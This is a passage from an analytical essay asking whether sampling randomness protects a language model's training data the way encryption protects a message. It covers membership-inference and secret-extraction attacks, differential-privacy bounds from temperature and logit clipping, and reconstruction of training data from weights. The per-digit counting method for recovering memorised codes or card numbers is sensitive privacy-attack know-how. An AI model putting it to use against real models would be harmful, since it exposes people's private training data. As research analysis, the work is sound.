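The attackers so far could either read the model's probabilities or recognise the right answer when it appeared, for example by trying each code on the door. Suppose an attacker sees only sampled text and cannot try codes on the door. An eavesdropper on an encrypted message is in much the same position, so we can compare the two by playing the IND-CPA game with a language model.

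### The game with two codes

In this version of the game, the attacker names two door codes that differ in every digit, say 7391 and 2846. A referee picks one at random, trains the model on a sentence containing it, and gives the attacker one sampled answer to the prompt "The code for the side door is". The attacker must say which code the referee used.

At T = 1, the original toy model gives each right digit probability 0.5 and each wrong digit about 0.056. Suppose it outputs 7396, which matches 7391 in three places and 2846 in one. Each extra match multiplies the odds by nine, so the odds are 9² = 81 to 1 in favour of 7391. The best rule is therefore to name the code that matches more digits and toss a coin if they tie.

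At T = 1, the right code matches more digits than the other code 85.8 percent of the time, and the two tie 10.9 percent of the time. The attacker wins whenever the right code matches more digits and wins half of the ties, so it wins 91 percent of the time. At T = 2, the right code matches more digits 55.5 percent of the time and the two tie 31.1 percent of the time, so the attacker wins 71 percent of the time.

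| What the attacker receives | Chance of winning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 100% | 0.50 |
| One sample at T = 1 | 91% | 0.41 |
| One sample at T = 2 | 71% | 0.21 |
| A semantically secure ciphertext | barely above 50% | negligible |

At T = 2 the whole code appears in only one answer in 256, but a partly wrong answer is still evidence for the right code. Similar codes are harder to tell apart. If two codes differ in only one digit, the attacker picks the right one 72 percent of the time at T = 1 and 58 percent at T = 2.

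### More answers

An attacker who can ask again adds up the matches over all the answers. The chance of winning rises quickly:

| Answers | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | 99% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

This attacker therefore needs about 15 more answers if the temperature is doubled. Against good encryption, the attacker would have only a negligible advantage even with a million ciphertexts.

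The noise averages out because every answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. If a digit has probability p, its share of n answers will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times as many answers halve the error. For the right digit at T = 2, where p is 0.25, the typical error is 0.043 after 100 answers, 0.022 after 400 and 0.004 after 10,000. The gap between the right digit's probability and a wrong one's stays at 0.167, and the error soon becomes much smaller than that.

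Anyone can count how often a language model answers 7, because its answers are in plain text. Like the model's answers, repeated encryptions of one message are fresh random draws, but counting them doesn't help an attacker who can't tell which message a ciphertext stands for.

### One digit at a time

The attacker can recover the code without starting from two candidates. Suppose the model samples at T = 2 and the attacker asks for the first digit 100 times. The 7 should come up about 25 times and each other digit about 8 times. The 7 will be the most common answer in about 99 percent of such attempts. The attacker then adds the 7 to the prompt, asks for the next digit 100 times, and repeats this for the remaining digits. Recovering the whole code this way takes 400 answers and succeeds about 95 percent of the time. At T = 1, about 20 answers per digit give similar reliability.

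This attack also removes most of the protection that sampling gives to long secrets. Suppose the model has memorised a sixteen-digit card number as well as it memorised the door code. At T = 2, it gives each digit correctly with probability 0.25, so the chance that one answer contains the whole number is 0.25^16, or about one in four billion. But an attacker can estimate the probabilities for each digit separately. With 200 answers per digit, or 3,200 in total, the attacker will almost always get the whole number right.

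An attacker needs more answers when memorisation is weak, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the right digit and a wrong one. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.12 and each wrong digit about 0.098, the attacker needs about 4,000 answers per digit. A service that limits requests may not allow that many, but breaking good encryption would take far more work.

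### Why real models are messier

Counting sampled answers recovers the model's probabilities, even when they favour a wrong answer. In the altered door code, the wrong digit 4 is slightly more probable than the right digit 9, so an attacker who counts enough answers will find that 4 is more common and get the code wrong. An attacker who could read the probabilities directly would make the same mistake. Either attacker could keep both digits as possibilities, but would then have no sure way to choose between the two complete codes.

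The attacker also needs a baseline. In the two-code game, that was the rival code. Someone who suspects a single code must know how often a model that wasn't trained on it would output a 7, since models output some numbers more often than others anyway.

Confirming a guess is also difficult because many words in ordinary text are improbable even in the right context. A word with probability 0.001 will be missing from 100 answers about nine times in ten, and a word with probability 0.00001 will almost always be missing, so a count of zero hardly distinguishes them. Attackers can't see where tokens begin and end, so they usually count words. Chat models don't simply continue a text, so the attacker has to instruct them to supply the next word.

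### Attacks on real models

Researchers study this problem as membership inference. They usually report a score called AUC, which can be explained with a game like the one above. The attacker receives one text from the training data (a member) and one from outside it (a non-member), and uses the model to guess which is the member. The AUC is the share of pairs the attacker gets right, so 0.5 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect.

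Two benchmarks recur in this work. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. MIMIR takes both from the Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on, and its non-members come from the part held out of training.

The simplest attack is described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025). They give the model the first half of a text, draw 50 continuations and measure how much of the real second half appears in them as shared runs of words. The attack worked better with more continuations, and best at a temperature near 1. A higher temperature makes the continuations more varied but moves them further from the model's real probabilities.

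Comparing whole continuations loses much of the signal, because a continuation drifts away from the original text after a wrong word. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETAL, an attack that avoids this by giving the model the correct text up to each position and looking only at the next token. PETAL queries the model once per position, so it can't count how often each token appears. It measures how close in meaning the model's token is to the real one and converts that into an estimated probability, using a formula fitted on GPT-2 XL, an older open model.

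On WikiMIA, PETAL scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on four open models, within 0.01 of the simplest attack that reads the real probabilities. The researchers mostly used greedy decoding. When they tried top-p sampling with p = 0.95, the score fell by 0.03 on one model and by 0.01 or less on the other three. Random output was thus almost as useful to this attacker as fixed output, even with one draw per position.

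*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes SimMIA, an attack that samples 100 next words at every position in a passage and scores how close they are in meaning to the real word. It then repeats the process with unrelated text in front of the passage, which disturbs the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. Sampling whole continuations instead of single words lowered the AUC on medium-length passages from 0.75 to 0.50, which is chance level.

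The same study also directly measured what an operator gains by withholding probabilities. It used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that can return the probabilities of the tokens it generates. On a set of recent Wikipedia texts, SimMIA scored 0.85 from sampled text alone and 0.94 with the probabilities, so most of the signal was available without them.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes the attack closest to the counting argument. The attack estimates each word's probability from 100 draws and averages the logarithms over the passage. Plain counting alone scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.65 on the three passage lengths in WikiMIA, using the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. In Yi and Li's tests of the same model and benchmark, the real probabilities scored 0.64, 0.60 and 0.65. Sampling noise therefore hid very little, and nothing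 measurable on the longest passages.

The full attack gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. It also compares the estimates for a passage placed after known members with those for the same passage placed after known non-members. These changes raised the average AUC over four models to between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on passage length. In tests on one model, the AUC stopped improving after about 70 draws per word. The attacker must already know that a few texts are members. When Niu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled six of the fourteen example texts, the AUC on that model fell from 0.85 to 0.49.

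The table sets text-only attacks beside the best attack on the same texts that could read probabilities:

| Source | Model and texts | Text only | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallinan and colleagues | Llama 1 65B, WikiMIA | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Hallinan and colleagues | TÜLU 65B, fine-tuning data | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-Doctor 3B, fine-tuning data | 0.87 | 0.86 |
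| Yi and Li | Pythia 6.9B, MIMIR | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Yi and Li | GPT-4.1-mini, recent Wikipedia | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Text-only attacks usually perform slightly worse than attacks that use the model's probabilities, and they need far more queries. An attacker with the probabilities can score a passage in a single pass through the model. The method of Niu and colleagues takes 100 draws per word for each of three versions of the prompt, so a 32-word passage requires over 9,000 one-word answers. They therefore used only ten draws per word on commercial models, and the AUC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

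These scores on commercial models are not very reliable. Yi and Li reported an AUC of 0.87 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, but Niu and colleagues got 0.61 when they ran the same attack on the same model and benchmark. Both tests used only about 240 texts, so some of the gap may be chance, but it is wide enough to suggest that the set-ups also differed.

### Asking about a person

An attacker may care more about whether the training data mentioned a certain person than about recovering an exact passage. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests for this by giving the model a person's name and a list of related names as clues, asking who the person is, and checking whether the answers agree. In one version, the attacker sends the same prompt at 14 different temperatures. The answers should stay much the same if the model learned about the person in training, and vary if it is making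 them up. The randomness helps the attacker here because it reveals where the model is uncertain.

On OpenLLaMA 7B, an open model with public training data, the best version reached an AUC of 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations, and no version needed more than 25 requests per name. PETAL, which the researchers adapted for comparison, scored 0.80 and 0.69. They did not compare their method with attacks that use the model's output probabilities.

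These scores probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The researchers invented each non-member by joining halves of two real names and taking clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages, while the clues for each real person all came from one article. A model might therefore give consistent answers about the real people partly because their clues fit together. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, sometimes replied to the invented cases that the list looked like a random assortment. A fairer test would use real but obscure people whose clues fit together.

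### Do the benchmarks measure membership?

A similar doubt applies to most work on membership inference. If members and non-members differ in some way unrelated to training, an attack can score well without detecting any memory. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier to sort WikiMIA's texts by their word counts, without using a language model. At a threshold that misclassified 5 percent of non-members as members, it caught 94.7 percent of members, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. The classifier could separate the two groups because the non-members, articles from 2023, use different words from the members, which were written before 2017.

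MIMIR has a subtler flaw. Its creators removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data but did not filter the members the same way, so the two groups differ slightly. On some parts of MIMIR, a word-counting classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.86. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe mismatches in newer text benchmarks too, including one from Hallinan and colleagues.

The choice of texts can matter a lot. Hallinan and colleagues' attack scored 0.84 on GPT-4 when the non-members were recent Wikipedia articles, but 0.57 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. They suggest that newer OpenAI models protect privacy better, but that holds only on the harder benchmark. On the easier one, the attack scored higher on GPT-4 and GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Old and new versions of an article also share much of their wording, so some of the drop from 0.84 to 0.57 would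 occur even if the attack worked.

Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to divide the texts. The developers of Pythia shuffled the training data and published copies of the model from different points in training. Wang's team took a copy from step 97,000 and treated the text it had already seen as members and the text still to come as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them, and word-counting classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Six published attacks, all with access to probabilities, also did no better than chance, scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 on models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

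*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly less pessimistic results. The study matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68 on the OLMo 2 models. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, while the simplest probability attack scored only 0.56 on data from the main training stage. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, some scores changed by as much as 0.42.

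In defence of the attacks, He et al. argue that telling training text from later text is useful in practice, whatever causes the difference. This is not very convincing, since a word-counting program can do the same without the model. Hallinan et al. acknowledge the flaw but point out that companies keep their training data secret, which leaves few other ways to test commercial models. A better reply is that stronger attacks exist. Wang et al. cite recent work showing that attacks can succeed even on text from the main training stage if the attacker trains many comparison models, though they lacked the resources to run those attacks on their own benchmark.

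Fine-tuning data also seems easier to detect, since the model is trained on a smaller set of texts, often several times. The high scores for TÜLU and Llama-Doctor in the table fit this explanation. But the non-members for TÜLU came from different instruction datasets, so some of its score may again reflect differences between the datasets rather than whether the model was trained on them.

The weak results on ordinary training text don't show that sampling hides memorised secrets. The attacks in the cleaner tests failed even though they could read the model's probabilities, so the model had memorised little of those texts. A model typically sees a web page once or a few times among billions of others, which barely changes the probability it gives that page. Memorising a secret raises its probability a great deal, so an attacker has a much larger change to detect.

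A biased benchmark can still show how much sampling hides, because the same bias affects an attacker who reads the probabilities and one who estimates them from text. The small gaps between their scores are therefore informative even where the scores are too high. To measure the risk to an actual secret, researchers would do better to repeat the two-code game on real models, planting one of two random codes and sampling the answers. Because a coin toss decides which code is planted, a word-counting program could only guess which one it was.

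## When does sampling carry a provable guarantee?

The attacks on sampled text succeeded against particular models at particular settings, so some other setting might still stop every attacker. There is a serious argument that one does. Sampling the next token uses the same calculation as a procedure that privacy researchers designed to hide individual records, and that procedure has a proven guarantee. On this view, an operator only needs to set the temperature high enough, without adding extra noise or retraining the model.

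Some systems rely on this argument. *PrivacyRestore* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hide sensitive details in the questions people send to a chatbot. It advises the server to sample its answers, "enabling the output to be protected by the Exponential Mechanism", and mostly uses T = 1. If this is right, nearly every chatbot already has this protection.

### What differential privacy promises

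The guarantee in question is differential privacy. It concerns pairs of datasets that are identical except for one record, such as one person's email. A randomised program is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair D and D′ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S]

A weaker version adds a small failure allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

An old survey technique shows how randomness can provide a provable guarantee. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

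Suppose an attacker thinks a record is equally likely to have been in the data or not. After the attacker sees one output, the odds can be at most e^ε to 1. The attacker is then right at most 52 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 and at most 73 percent at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995 percent, so the guarantee is very weak.

A small ε also protects the content of a secret. A model trained without the door code outputs it about once in 10,000 answers. If a single answer were 1-differentially private, a model with the code in one training record could output it at most about 2.7 times in 10,000. If ten records contained the code, the factor would be e^10, or about 22,000, and the guarantee would no longer give a useful limit.

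### Sampling as the exponential mechanism

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published in 2007, chooses one item from a list without revealing much about the data behind the choice. Each item y gets a score q(y) that depends on the data. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that any item's score can change when one record changes. The mechanism picks y with probability proportional to exp(ε q(y) / (2Δ)), and its choice is ε-differentially private.

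Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that a language model already does this. Softmax sampling picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z / T), where z is its logit. If we treat the logits as the scores, the two formulas match when 1/T equals ε/2Δ, which gives

ε = 2Δ / T

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, give a short direct proof:

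1. Assume that changing one record changes no token's logit by more than Δ.
2. Then exp(z / T) changes by at most a factor of e^(Δ/T) for each token, up or down.
3. The softmax denominator is the sum of these terms, so it also changes by at most a factor of e^(Δ/T).
4. A token's probability is its own term divided by the sum. At worst, the term rises by the full factor while the sum falls by the full factor, so the probability changes by at most e^(2Δ/T).

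Token probabilities multiply along an answer, so the privacy losses add. An answer of L tokens has a privacy loss of at most 2ΔL/T. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, the loss is at most 0.2 per token and at most 10 for a 50-token answer.

The proof is correct, and it covers every attacker, however clever, who sees only the sampled text and doesn't know the random draws. Yang and Zhu had in mind a company database that an AI system consults while answering, but the proof doesn't depend on how a record affects the logits, so it would work equally well for a record in the training data. The difficulty is that step 1 needs a value for Δ.

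### The price of hiding the door code

In the door-code example we can calculate Δ because we have both the model that saw the code and the model that didn't. The model that saw the code gives the right digit a logit ln 9 (about 2.2) higher than the others, and the other model gives all ten digits the same logit, so we can take Δ = ln 9.

At T = 1, the right digit has probability 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in the other, so the true privacy loss is ln 5, or 1.61, per digit. The loss for the whole code is 6.4, which is the logarithm of 625, the factor by which training made the code more likely. The formula gives a looser limit of 17.6 because it also covers records that raise some logits while lowering others.

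| Temperature | True loss for the code | Limit from the formula | The code appears in one answer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 17.6 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 9,200 |

A temperature of T = 10 would give a respectable guarantee for one answer, but the privacy loss adds up over queries, and 100 answers contain 400 digits. To keep the total at ε = 1, the temperature must be 2 × 2.2 × 400, or about 1,760. The right digit then has probability 0.1001, so the model picks digits almost uniformly at random. In the hybrid argument for encryption, the bounds on an attacker's advantage also add up over messages, but the bound for each message can be as small as 2^-100.

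Simple addition is pessimistic because it assumes that every token gives away the maximum and that all of them point the same way. Some draws are evidence that the record was in the data and others are evidence that it wasn't, so the total tends to grow with the square root of the number of tokens. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) uses a form of accounting that takes advantage of this. Each token adds Δ²/(2T²) to a running total, which a standard formula converts to ε and δ at the end. For the door code, with δ at one in a million, this lowers the required temperature to about 235. That is much lower than simple addition requires, but the model would still be choosing tokens almost at random.

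### Nobody knows Δ for a real model

For a real model, Δ is the largest change that any record could make to any token's logit in any context. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, note that computing such worst cases exactly is infeasible in general and that there are still no tight bounds for neural network training.

Yang and Zhu assume a value of Δ without deriving one. They put a database of cybersecurity incidents in GPT-2's prompt and asked for the most frequent type of attack, then repeated this with one record changed. They drew 250 answers at each of several lengths and temperatures from 0.1 to 2. The two sets of answers generally became more alike as the temperature rose, as the theory predicts. But they tested only one pair of databases, which isn't enough to establish the worst case over all pairs.

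For training data, assuming a small Δ comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model can't memorise a secret unless training on it moves some logits a lot, so Δ is large exactly when the secret needs protection.

The claim in *PrivacyRestore* has the same problem. The paper compares the softmax formula with the exponential mechanism and derives a privacy loss of 2Δ/T per token, but Zeng and colleagues give no value for Δ. Their answers run to as many as 1,024 tokens at T = 1, so the total loss could reach 2,048Δ, or about 20 even if Δ were only 0.01. All softmax sampling satisfies the formula for some Δ, so without a value for Δ the formula doesn't guarantee any particular level of privacy.

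Zeng and colleagues also tested their answers against attacks, which did badly. One attack tried to infer the user's private attributes, and its score stayed between 0.092 and 0.097 out of 1 as the temperature rose from 0.75 to 1.75. If sampling were protecting the attributes, the score should have dropped noticeably, because the formula's limit falls by more than half over that range. The protection more likely comes from an earlier step, in which their system deletes the sensitive phrases before the question leaves the user's device and sends only a noisy numerical summary of them. That step has its own proof, which doesn't rely on sampling the answer.

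### Forcing a limit by clipping

An operator who doesn't know Δ can bound it by clipping the logits. Clipping raises every logit below some value b₁ to b₁ and lowers every logit above a larger value b₂ to b₂. No record can then change a logit by more than b₂ − b₁, whatever the model has learned.

The systems that use this mostly protect a document in the model's input. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, introduce DP-Prompt, which asks a model to paraphrase a private text, such as a review whose style might identify its author, and releases the paraphrase. They prove that a paraphrase of n tokens has a privacy loss of at most 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T. Any two documents count as neighbours, so the guarantee covers the whole text and not just one record in it. The theorem assumes that the model didn't train on the private documents,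 and they concede that this may not hold for the public reviews they tested on.

The logits of real models cover a wide range. Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, measured them in FLAN-T5-base, a small open model from Google, and chose to clip at −19.23 and 7.48. The range is 26.71, so at T = 1 a single token costs up to 53. They used the model to rewrite blog posts, then trained a classifier on the rewritten posts to recognise the authors. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when GPT-2 finds a text less natural:

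| Rewriting method | Temperature | Perplexity | Similarity to the original | Author recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original posts) | – | 41 | 1.00 | 66.5 |
| Clipped, ε = 25 per token | 2.1 | 8,770 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| Clipped, ε = 50 per token | 1.1 | 1,234 | 0.60 | 33.5 |
| Clipped, ε = 100 per token | 0.53 | 928 | 0.81 | 52.8 |
| Clipped, ε = 250 per token | 0.21 | 905 | 0.83 | 57.4 |
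| Top-k with k = 3, no guarantee | 1 | 837 | 0.79 | 49.9 |

Only the first clipped setting hid the authors well, and its output was close to gibberish. Even at that setting, a 100-token post would have a total ε of 2,500. Sampling from the three most probable tokens carries no guarantee, but it hid authors better than clipping did at ε = 100 or above.

Clipping whole logits can't give both a small ε and readable text. The ε limit applies to any two sets of logits within the clipping range, including the set in which all logits are equal and every token is equally likely. So if an entire answer has a total ε of 1, the model can be at most 2.7 times as likely to write a readable answer as a program that picks tokens at random, which essentially never writes one. The same clipping would also protect a record in the training data, but only by hiding nearly everything else the model had learned.

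### Fluent results that the proof doesn't cover

Some published results look much better than this. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2 to paraphrase and, for their proof, limited its logits to between 0 and 1, so that each token sampled at temperature T adds at most 2/T to the privacy loss. They used it to rewrite film reviews by ten authors and trained a classifier on the rewritten versions to identify the author. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.98 on the originals to between 0.62 and 0.66. The rewritten reviews were at least as fluent as the originals, as measured by GPT-2.

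These figures hardly changed between T = 0.1 and T = 20, even though the privacy limit changes by a factor of 200. If all logits lie between 0 and 1, then at T = 20 no token can be more than 1.05 times as likely as any other, so the model would have chosen almost evenly among about 50,000 tokens and could not have produced fluent text. The experiments probably did not apply the limit in the way the proof requires.

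Utpala and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They ran their main tests without clipping, partly because ChatGPT doesn't reveal its logits. They argue that the guarantee still holds because computers can only store numbers up to a certain size. That is true, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful. Their open models ran in a 16-bit format that stores numbers up to 65,504, so a 150-token paraphrase at T = 1.5 could have an ε of about 26 million.

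The paraphrases helped hide authors' identities. With ChatGPT at T = 1.5, a classifier trained to identify authors from only the original film reviews scored 54 percent lower on the paraphrases, while the reviews' sentiment remained as easy to recognise. A classifier trained on paraphrases scored only 10 percent lower. This benefit comes from rewording the text and has little to do with the theorem.

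The usual ways of cutting off unlikely tokens also break the proof. Suppose a token is among the 40 most probable when a certain record is in the data and falls to 41st place when it isn't. Top-40 sampling then gives the token a positive probability in one case and zero in the other, so no finite ε can bound the ratio between them. An attacker who sees the token once knows that the record was there. Top-p sampling has the same problem. When Utpala and colleagues tried top-40 sampling on one open model at T = 1.75, the output became more usable, with the sentiment score rising from 0.36 to 0.64, but the score for identifying authors also rose, from 0.05 to 0.27.

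Sampling fewer tokens can reduce the total privacy loss. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on the user's device that finds the sensitive phrases in a question and rewrites only those. The program clips the logits and sets the temperature based on the total ε allowed. For example, with 20 rewritten tokens, a logit range of 10 and a total ε of 100, the temperature would be 4. The guarantee covers only the phrases that the program detects. The program copies everything else word for word, including any secret it overlooks.

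### Clipping only what the private text adds

Clipping whole logits is wasteful because most of what they encode is not private, including the strong preferences among tokens that a model needs to produce grammatical English. Vinod and colleagues avoid this waste with *InvisibleInk*, which they use to write realistic but artificial documents, such as hospital discharge notes, based on a set of real ones.

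For each new token, the software runs the model once with each of B real notes in the prompt and once with no note. The run without a note gives the public logits, which don't depend on any patient. The software subtracts these from the logits for each note, clips each difference to between −C and C, averages the clipped differences over the B notes, and adds the average back to the public logits. It then samples as usual at temperature T. One note can change each logit by at most C/B, so the privacy loss per token is at most 2C/(BT).

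The differences have about a tenth of the spread of the logits themselves, so clipping at C = 1 leaves more than 95 percent of them unchanged. Clipping whole logits takes a value of about 8. The method can also cut off unlikely tokens safely, because it chooses which tokens to allow from the public logits alone and no patient's note influences the choice. A small margin in this step admits about ten extra tokens when k is around 100.

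Sampling can hide a secret at an ordinary temperature. For a 500-token text based on seven notes at T = 1.1, with δ at one in a million, a total ε of 10 allows a C of about 0.57. Each token then has an ε of about 0.15, and simple addition would give a total of 74. If one of the seven notes contained our door code, and the public model had no information about it, the note could raise the probability of each correct digit from 0.1 to at most 0.114. The whole code would appear at most 1.7 times in 10,000 attempts instead of once.

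Vinod and colleagues measured quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of generated texts resembles real ones. They used a model with 1.1 billion weights and generated 1,000 discharge notes. With no real notes to work from, the best settings scored 68.6 percent. The scores with real notes were:

| Method | Real notes per text | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
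| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Earlier method that clips whole logits | 127 | no text | 70.1% |

The real notes added almost nothing at ε = 1. They helped at ε = 10, but a limit of 10 alone would let an attacker be almost certain whether a patient's note was used. Actual attackers would probably be much less successful than the limit allows, although the proof doesn't establish that. Each artificial note drew on a different batch of real ones, so the privacy losses did not add up across the 1,000 artificial notes. They would add up if a service kept answering questions about the same files.

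The guarantee covers only the notes in the prompt. *InvisibleInk* leaves the public logits unclipped, so if the public model memorised a door code during training, the code is as likely to appear in the output as it would be without the method.

### Guarantees for text the model trained on

A few methods apply the same idea to private training data. They split the data into parts, fine-tune a separate copy of a public model on each part, and combine the copies' predictions with the public model's before sampling. Each record influences only some of the copies, so these methods can limit its effect on the output however training works. *Submix* (2022) describes one such method, which puts each user's data in a single part.

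Another, called PMixED, comes from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024). For every token, it pulls each copy's probabilities towards the public model's until they are within a set distance, averages the results and samples from the average. The operator must decide in advance how many tokens the privacy budget will cover, and the pull is stronger when the budget covers more tokens. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested PMixED on GPT-2, it kept at most 56 percent of the improvement the private data could bring. With a budget covering a million tokens, it kept between 1 and 3 percent.

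This weakness is hard to avoid when the privacy protection is applied to the output. If a model is trained with noise, the privacy loss is fixed once training ends, however many questions the model then answers. If a method protects each answer instead, the loss grows with every token.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani avoid most of the loss by using a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which assumes that the secret was chosen at random from a known set of possibilities. They divide the private data into 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly half, train a small add-on to GPT-2 for each subset, and secretly pick one subset as the real one. All 128 versions vote on each token. If they agree, an attacker learns nothing from the vote about which subset is real, so the software adds no noise. If they disagree, it adds noise in proportion to the disagreement. After a million tokens,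 an attacker trying to tell whether a record is in the real subset would be right at most 51.08 percent of the time, and the method kept 98 percent of the benefit it would have had without noise.

They then made some of the versions memorise a canary. At a setting where an attacker could not tell whether the real subset contained the canary, the system still output it. It did so about equally often whether or not the version trained on the real subset had memorised it. The guarantee hid which subset was real but left the canary readable to anyone. Differential privacy with a small ε would have prevented this for a secret found in only one record, because it limits how much more likely the system is to output the secret than if no version had been trained on it.

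## Where would randomness have to enter to protect training data as it protects a message?

Sampling adds randomness after the model has learned the secret, whereas encryption adds it while computing the ciphertext. To copy encryption, we first have to decide what in a language model corresponds to the ciphertext, which could be the text it writes or the weights that training produces.

### The output as the ciphertext

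If we treat the model's output as the ciphertext, the memorised door code is the message and the random draws in sampling are the random coins used in encryption. The two-code game is already evidence against this comparison, because the operator keeps giving freshly sampled answers that depend on the same code for as long as the service runs, and each answer gives the attacker far more than a negligible advantage.

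A deeper problem is that a chatbot's answers have to make sense to customers who have no key, whereas a ciphertext looks like noise to anyone without one. An attacker can read whatever the customer can. Encrypting the answer on its way to the customer hides it only from people intercepting the connection.

### The weights as the ciphertext

The other possibility is to treat training as the encryption, with the training data as the message and the finished weights as the ciphertext. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, and some add noise to the updates. These random choices could serve as the encryption's randomness. Developers make them once, so an attacker who asks the model a million questions is still studying a single ciphertext.

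A version of encrypt-and-compare also applies to this mapping. Anyone who knows the training procedure can train a model on a guess at the training data and compare the result with the released weights.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the training procedure, the final weights and every training record except one. In one version, the attacker also has two candidates for the missing record and must work out which one the developer picked at random. This is essentially the IND-CPA game, with weights in place of a ciphertext. If training is deterministic, the attacker can train a model on each candidate, check which one matches the released weights, and always identify the right record.

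Almost no real attacker would know this much. Balle and colleagues assumed it because a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones. Cryptographers let the attacker choose both messages for the same reason.

### Recovering a missing image

An attacker who hasn't narrowed the secret record to two candidates could in principle train one model for each possible record. That would take 10,000 training runs for a four-digit door code, and far too many for a photograph. Balle and colleagues instead trained thousands of small image classifiers on the known records plus one extra image, a different one each time. They then trained a second network to work out the extra image from a classifier's weights, and applied it to the released classifier.

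The experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The table gives the average squared error per pixel, so lower is better. The first row is a baseline, the error for the most similar image the attacker already had.

| What the attacker uses | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar known image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Weights, with the starting weights known | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
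| Only the classifier's raw scores, with the starting weights known | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Weights, with the starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

When the attacker knew the starting weights, the reconstructions were much closer to the missing image than anything already in the attacker's collection. The attack failed when the attacker didn't know them, even after the researchers trained 500 classifiers from different starting weights for each of 10,000 images.

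The order of the data mattered less. An attacker who didn't know the order could still succeed when each training step changed the weights only slightly. Larger steps made the attack harder because different orders then led to very different weights.

So the random starting weights work somewhat like the randomness in encryption, but they are a weak defence. A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. The attacker will also often know the starting weights, because many developers fine-tune a public model or publish code with a fixed seed. For simple models such as logistic regression, the starting weights don't matter because training to completion leads to the same best weights from any starting point, and Balle and colleagues give a formula that recovers the missing record exactly.

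Random starting weights protect a language model's secrets even less. Two models that start from different weights and train on the same door code end up with different weights, but both may answer 7391. An attacker can ignore the weights and type the prompt. The random start is much like a random number attached to a deterministic ciphertext, since it changes the weights but doesn't remove what the model learned from the code.

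### Why useful data cannot be semantically secure

There is a general argument that no choice of randomness can give a useful database semantic security. It starts from the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 proposal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without access. If we replace "database" with "ciphertext", this is close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later.

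Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), shows that no useful database can meet this goal in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. The database is useful, so its answers tell users things they could not have predicted.
2. It also contains a sensitive fact that is hard to guess without it.
3. The attacker may have other information, for example from newspapers or public records, and we can't say in advance what it will be.
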